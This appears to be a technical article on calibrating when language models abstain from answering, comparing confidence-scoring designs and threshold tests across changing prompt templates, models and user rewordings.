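Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, face the same difficulty as token probabilities because the activations depend on all the text the model has processed, including the template. A probe might learn to ignore the template's wording, but only a test under new wordings would show this. Xia and colleagues compared the score stability of ten methods, though not their risk, and found that trained classifiers were not consistently more stable than token probability.

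### Scoring the answer in a separate prompt

Computing the confidence score in a separate, fixed prompt removes part of the problem. The system generates an answer under any template, then puts only the question and the answer into the fixed prompt and computes the score there. If the answering template changes but the answer's text does not, the score is exactly the same, so level shifts and ranking changes can come only from answers that changed.

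*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a selector of this kind. The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen3-14B on 8,000 question–answer pairs to predict whether each answer was correct, without access to the answering prompt. On TriviaQA, averaged over two thresholds, the system answered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With a calibrated filter based on the untrained model's own judgement of each answer, the figures were 20.2% and 23.0%. The researchers did not change the answering template, so they did not test the expected stability.

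The design cannot protect against a template that makes the model answer worse. Qwen's failure under the reasoning template probably involved new wrong answers, and a separate scorer would have to recognise them as wrong. It might fail to do so. When the researchers moved their selector from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the system scored worse than one that never answers. Changes of style also reach the scorer, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different inputs, so the operator should reduce answers to a standard form first. The wording of the second prompt has to stay exactly the same, and the prompt adds another model call per answer.

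### Letting the model decide

Many systems have no numerical confidence score. Instead, the prompt instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when it is unsure, and the system abstains when the model gives that reply. This makes the template part of the abstention rule, so changing the template changes the rule.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added an "Unknown" option to 1,000 true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy over all questions fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate", or even with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Some models wrote that they were using the unrelated word as a placeholder for uncertainty.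 Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had little effect.

The reported averages imply that the "Unknown" option cut the error rate among the answers given from about 21% to about 9%, so the models did abstain selectively. Ling and colleagues argue that much of this abstention is an artefact, because the models got about 66% of the withheld questions right once the option was removed. But guessing gets half of such questions right, so if a model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, 66% would mean that it knew only about a third of them. An operator with a 10% risk budget would also want to withhold answers that are wrong a third of the time. However, the operator can't control how often a model abstains. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69% of the questions in one dataset and 22% in the other, and about 24% of the answers it still gave in the first dataset were wrong.

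The same sentence can also have very different effects on different models. In the I-CALM experiments, when a prompt invited models to say "I don't know", Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. I-CALM's own prompt adds stated rewards for right answers and abstentions, a request for a confidence number, and a short list of principles such as telling the truth. With all three additions, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the rewards, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Without the confidence request, it answered only 25% and got 26% of those wrong, so a developer who removed the request because nobody was using the number would have more than halved the share of questions answered.

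### Stating the threshold in the prompt

An operator might try to regain control by writing the threshold into the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests this with a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The study covers 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions, with t = 0.75 wherever the prompt states a threshold.

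| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule plus a request for brevity | 9% |
| Second paraphrase of the rule | 10% |
| Original scoring rule | 20% |
| Rule expressed as penalty points | 24% |
| First paraphrase of the rule | 35% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Changing the threshold t had almost no effect. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already 93% at t = 0.5, so it could not rise much, but four other models with rates between 38% and 66% rose by at most 3.4 points. With the original rule alone, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, in the worst case on 40% of the questions.

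Training the model to follow the threshold did not make its behaviour robust. After the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to the stated threshold, it answered 1% of the questions at t = 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." raised that to between 93% and 94%.

The study also applied thresholds outside the model, to the model's recalibrated probability that its answer was true. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, participation fell from 46% to 17% to 4%, and the accuracy of the answers given rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. The calibration used labels from the test questions, through cross-fitting, so accuracy would probably be lower elsewhere. An external threshold can lose its risk guarantee after a template change, but the operator can adjust it. When the model decides whether to answer by following the prompt, the operator can still use labelled questions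 to calculate an upper bound on the risk. If that bound is too high, the operator can only reword the prompt or apply an external threshold to the answers the model gives.

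## How should a system with many or changing templates be calibrated?

A deployed system often uses several prompt templates at once. A tutoring service might have one for quick answers, one that asks for reasoning and one for each customer school. Its developers may edit any of them every few weeks. The operator can set a separate threshold for each template, choose one threshold for the expected mix of templates, or look for one threshold that stays within budget under every template.

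The invented 100-question example shows how these designs differ. The comparison uses the template that lowered all the scores and the one that raised them, with 100 questions under each. The model gives the same answers under both templates, and 13 of the 100 are wrong. The table shows the most answers each design can release with a 10% risk budget, ignoring sampling error.

| Design | Threshold | Lower-scoring template | Higher-scoring template | Together |
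|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per template | 0.60 and 0.95 | 80 answered, 5 wrong | 80 answered, 5 wrong | 160 answered, 6.25% wrong |
| One for the mix | 0.60 | 80 answered, 5 wrong | 100 answered, 13 wrong | 180 answered, 10% wrong |
| One that suits both | 0.80 | 50 answered, 1 wrong | 80 answered, 5 wrong | 130 answered, 4.6% wrong |

Separate thresholds give the best result under each template, but the system has to know which template produced each answer. That is easy when the operator wrote the templates. The threshold for the mix releases the most answers, but it exceeds the error budget under one template and compensates by staying below it under the other. The threshold that keeps both templates within budget withholds 30 answers that would have been safe to release under the lower-scoring template.

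Pooling the scores also makes the risk curve less regular. For each template alone, the risk rises from 2% to 6.25% to 13% as the operator loosens the threshold. In the pooled data, it rises from 2% to 6.25% and then falls to 4.6%, because the best answers from the lower-scoring template are accepted only when the threshold reaches 0.80. Such bumps can make the search for a threshold unstable. For smooth losses, Angelopoulos proves a guarantee only if the measured risk crosses the budget steeply in one place and stays clear of it elsewhere, because otherwise adding or removing one calibration example could move the chosen threshold a long way.

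### An average can hide a failing template

When several templates are in use, the overall risk depends on each template's share of the traffic, w_j, and on how often the system answers under it:

overall risk = Σ_j w_j · participation_j · risk_j / Σ_j w_j · participation_j

Suppose Qwen3-4B receives 900 questions under the default template and 100 under the reasoning template, and the operator uses the default threshold for both. At the rates Salem and colleagues measured, the model answers about 782 of the 900 questions, 57 of them incorrectly, and about 67 of the 100, 14 of them incorrectly. The overall risk is 8.3%, within the 10% budget, but the risk under the reasoning template is 20.3%.

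More labels would not reveal the problem if the operator checked only the overall risk. With 4,000 labelled questions in the same 90-to-10 mix, this threshold would pass calibration more than nine times in ten, and correctly so, because the overall risk is within budget.

The result also depends on the mix of templates staying the same. If the reasoning template's share of traffic grows to about 25%, the overall risk reaches 10%, and if traffic is split equally, the risk is about 13%. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) makes the same point about prediction sets, for which calibration on pooled data is valid only for the mixture in that data.

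Whether the overall error rate is the right target depends on who gets the wrong answers. If every pupil uses both templates in the same proportions, each faces an error rate of about 8.3%. If one school always uses the reasoning template, one in five of the answers its pupils get is wrong, even if the overall rate is low.

### Testing one threshold on every template

To protect the users of every template with one threshold, the operator runs labelled questions under each of the J templates. For a candidate threshold, template j gives n_j answers, of which k_j are wrong. The threshold passes if

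U(k_j, n_j; δ/J) ≤ α for every template j

where U is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound with a failure probability of δ/J. All J bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the operator used the same questions for every template. The threshold is also within budget for any mix of these templates, because the overall risk is a weighted average of the risks under each one. The operator doesn't need to know the traffic shares.

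For a single shared threshold, dividing δ by J is safe but stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when one setting must satisfy several limits, the operator can test each limit at the full δ. An unsafe threshold exceeds the limit for at least one template, and to be accepted it must pass that template's test, which happens with probability at most δ.

Suppose three templates give 3 errors in 100 answers, 12 in 200 and none in 50. If the true risk were 10% for each template, the probabilities of results at least this good would be 0.008, 0.032 and 0.005. The largest is below 0.05, so the threshold passes at the full δ of 0.05. It fails with the correction, which lowers the cutoff to 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

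The correction is still necessary when the operator makes a separate claim about each template, for example by giving each its own threshold or choosing among those that pass. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) makes such claims when it tests a list of candidate prompts and returns a set in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt meets the risk limit.

With the correction, the minimum number of error-free answers needed per template grows slowly, from 29 for one template to 39 for three and 57 for twenty. The correction can still considerably reduce the share of questions the model answers. When Salem and colleagues divided δ among five overlapping groups of questions, Qwen answered 47.8% of the questions, compared with 58.4% without the correction. Neither version exceeded the error limit in any of 500 random splits. On MMLU-Pro, which has many more groups, violations rose from 0.6%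 to 14.0% without the correction, but the model answered fewer than 2% of the questions.

### Why the strictest separate threshold is not a proof

Calibrating each template separately and then applying the strictest threshold to all of them can raise the error rate for some templates. Suppose template A passes at 0.60 with 15 errors in 300 answers, while template B passes only at 0.90, so the operator uses 0.90 for both. If 50 of A's answers score above 0.90 and 10 of those are wrong, A's error rate rises from 5% to 20%. Testing A at 0.60 doesn't rule this out, because a low error rate across 300 answers doesn't limit the error rate among the 50 most confident.

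Prediction sets avoid this problem. Yang and Jin compute a set for each data source and return every candidate answer that appears in at least one set. The combined set contains the right answer whenever any of the separate sets does, so combining them cannot reduce coverage. Raising a threshold, by contrast, can remove right answers and keep wrong ones.

The shortcut is sound if less confident answers are always at least as likely to be wrong as more confident ones. This is the condition in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, and it has to hold under every template. The operator can avoid this assumption by running fixed-sequence testing under each template, on the same list of thresholds from strict to loose, and using the strictest of the resulting thresholds. That threshold has passed under every template. A joint search that stopped as soon as any template failed would return the same threshold,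 so the guarantee holds at the full δ.

Lin and Dong build a similar requirement into the loss. They replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This removes thresholds that pass only because of a random dip in the loss. Like COIN's rule, this method needs a sensible starting point. Without one, a single wrong answer at the top of the ranking would block all looser thresholds.

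### Evidence from groups of questions

The closest experimental evidence on separate thresholds is for groups of questions, not templates. Salem and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each difficulty level in the test where hard questions became more common and the template stayed the same.

| Model | Over budget, one threshold | Over budget, separate thresholds | Mean risk, one threshold | Mean risk, separate thresholds |
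|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 9.9% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

When difficulty was based on another model's scores instead of each model's own confidence, using a single threshold put Qwen over budget in 31% of the splits, Llama in 36% and Gemma in 39%. With separate thresholds, the rates were 2% for Qwen and Llama and 7% for Gemma.

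The low risks suggest that separate thresholds made the models abstain much more often, but Salem and colleagues don't report how often the models answered in this comparison. With their full method, which adds an overall threshold as a fallback, Qwen answered 35% of the questions under the same shift, down from 48% without the shift.

The analogy supports using a separate threshold for each template when the mix of templates may change. It is little help in estimating how much separate thresholds would reduce participation, because easy and hard questions differ in error rate by design, while two templates may have nearly the same error rate.

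The fallback would be risky for templates. When a question fails its group's threshold, the method applies an overall threshold, which Salem and colleagues calibrate on the questions that the group thresholds did not release. If templates replaced groups, the fallback could release answers that the reasoning template's threshold had withheld, and the only check on them would be an average over all templates. An operator who uses the method should drop the fallback and let the system abstain.

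### Templates the operator does not control

Developers often write only part of the text around a question. The company that hosts the model may change the hidden chat formatting or add a default instruction. Users add requests such as "explain your reasoning" or "one word only". A search tool may insert different documents for each question.

Calibration on known templates gives no guarantee for an unseen one. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) notes that existing methods for several data sources often assume that new inputs are a mixture of those sources. Its own, weaker condition is that at least one source could have produced each new input. If the input includes the whole prompt, a new template breaks even this condition, because none of the old templates could have produced that prompt.

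Testing more templates helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose an operator draws 20 templates at random from all those users might write, and the threshold is truly within budget under every one. The operator can then be 95% confident only that no more than 14% of the remaining templates are over budget. This calculation requires random sampling, so it doesn't apply to templates that a developer picks by hand.

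When users or tools add instructions or documents to the prompt, the operator can calibrate on a random sample of real requests that includes this added text. The usual guarantee then holds as long as the traffic stays the same, but only on average over requests, so a user who always adds an unusual instruction may face a much higher risk. For a hosted model, the operator can run a fixed set of questions every day and compare the scores with stored ones. A change larger than the normal variation between runs is a reason to recheck the threshold.

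The average also assumes that nobody chooses the wording to get a particular result. Someone who can choose it can look for a case in which the model is confidently wrong, and a guarantee about randomly drawn requests does not cover that case. A user can also find such a case by accident, by rewording a question until the system answers. Suppose two wordings each release 80 answers per 100 questions, 5 of them wrong. The second wording releases five answers that were withheld under the first, and all five are wrong. A user who tries the second wording whenever the system abstains on the first gets 85 answers, 10 of them wrong. The risk is then 11.8%, compared with 6.25% for either wording alone. If users often retry, the operator should calibrate on whole exchanges, including retries.

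### Moving a threshold to another model

Changing the model can shift the appropriate threshold even more than changing the template. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) compared six models that decide at each pause in a conversation whether an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate ranged from 0.205 to 0.725 across the models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered Gemma-3-270M's F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed hints and false alarms, by 28 points. They recommend recalibrating whenever the deciding model changes.

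Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, found that a threshold transferred between language models with little loss in F1. In their system, a small model decides when to offer help and a separate language model writes the suggestion. They chose a threshold using four language models and applied it to a fifth, where F1 was on average 0.4 points lower than with the best threshold for that model. The small model produced the scores throughout, so only the model writing the suggestions changed. F1 also varied little with the threshold, averaging between 70.4 and 73.1 for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6.

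Neither study measured the error rate among answered questions. Keeping the same scoring model may not be enough for abstention, because a new answering model can be wrong more often at the same score.

### What to store with a threshold

A threshold is calibrated for one combination of template, model version and scoring method, so the operator should store it with all three and recheck it when any of them changes.

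- **Template:** the full text, because a short description is not enough. Kim and Kang found that switching to their confidence prompt changed calibration error by an average of 0.287, up or down, when they started from a bare question. The change was only 0.113 when they started from an instruction to give a short answer, although neither starting prompt asked for confidence.
- **Model version:** the exact weights and their numerical precision. Salem and colleagues advise recalibrating from scratch after a change of precision, although they never tested a threshold moved from one precision to another.
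- **Scoring method:** the formula for the score, the temperature, the point in the output where the system reads the probabilities, and the rule that extracts the answer.

The software can compute a fingerprint of these settings for each request and abstain if no stored threshold matches that fingerprint. The fingerprint should cover the fixed text but not the question.

After a change, the operator runs the calibration questions under the new setup and tests the old threshold. This test needs no correction for searching, because the operator chose the threshold before seeing the new results. An operator who also wants to search for a better threshold on the same labels can split δ evenly between the test and the search.

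Each template change also adds another chance of error. With twelve changes a year and a 5% failure probability (δ) each time, the chance that at least one deployed threshold allows too many errors could reach 46% if the tests are independent. To keep that chance at 5% over the year, the operator has to divide δ by twelve, which raises the number of labelled answers needed for each test. Operators therefore need fewer labelled answers if they collect small edits and release them together, with one recheck for the whole batch.
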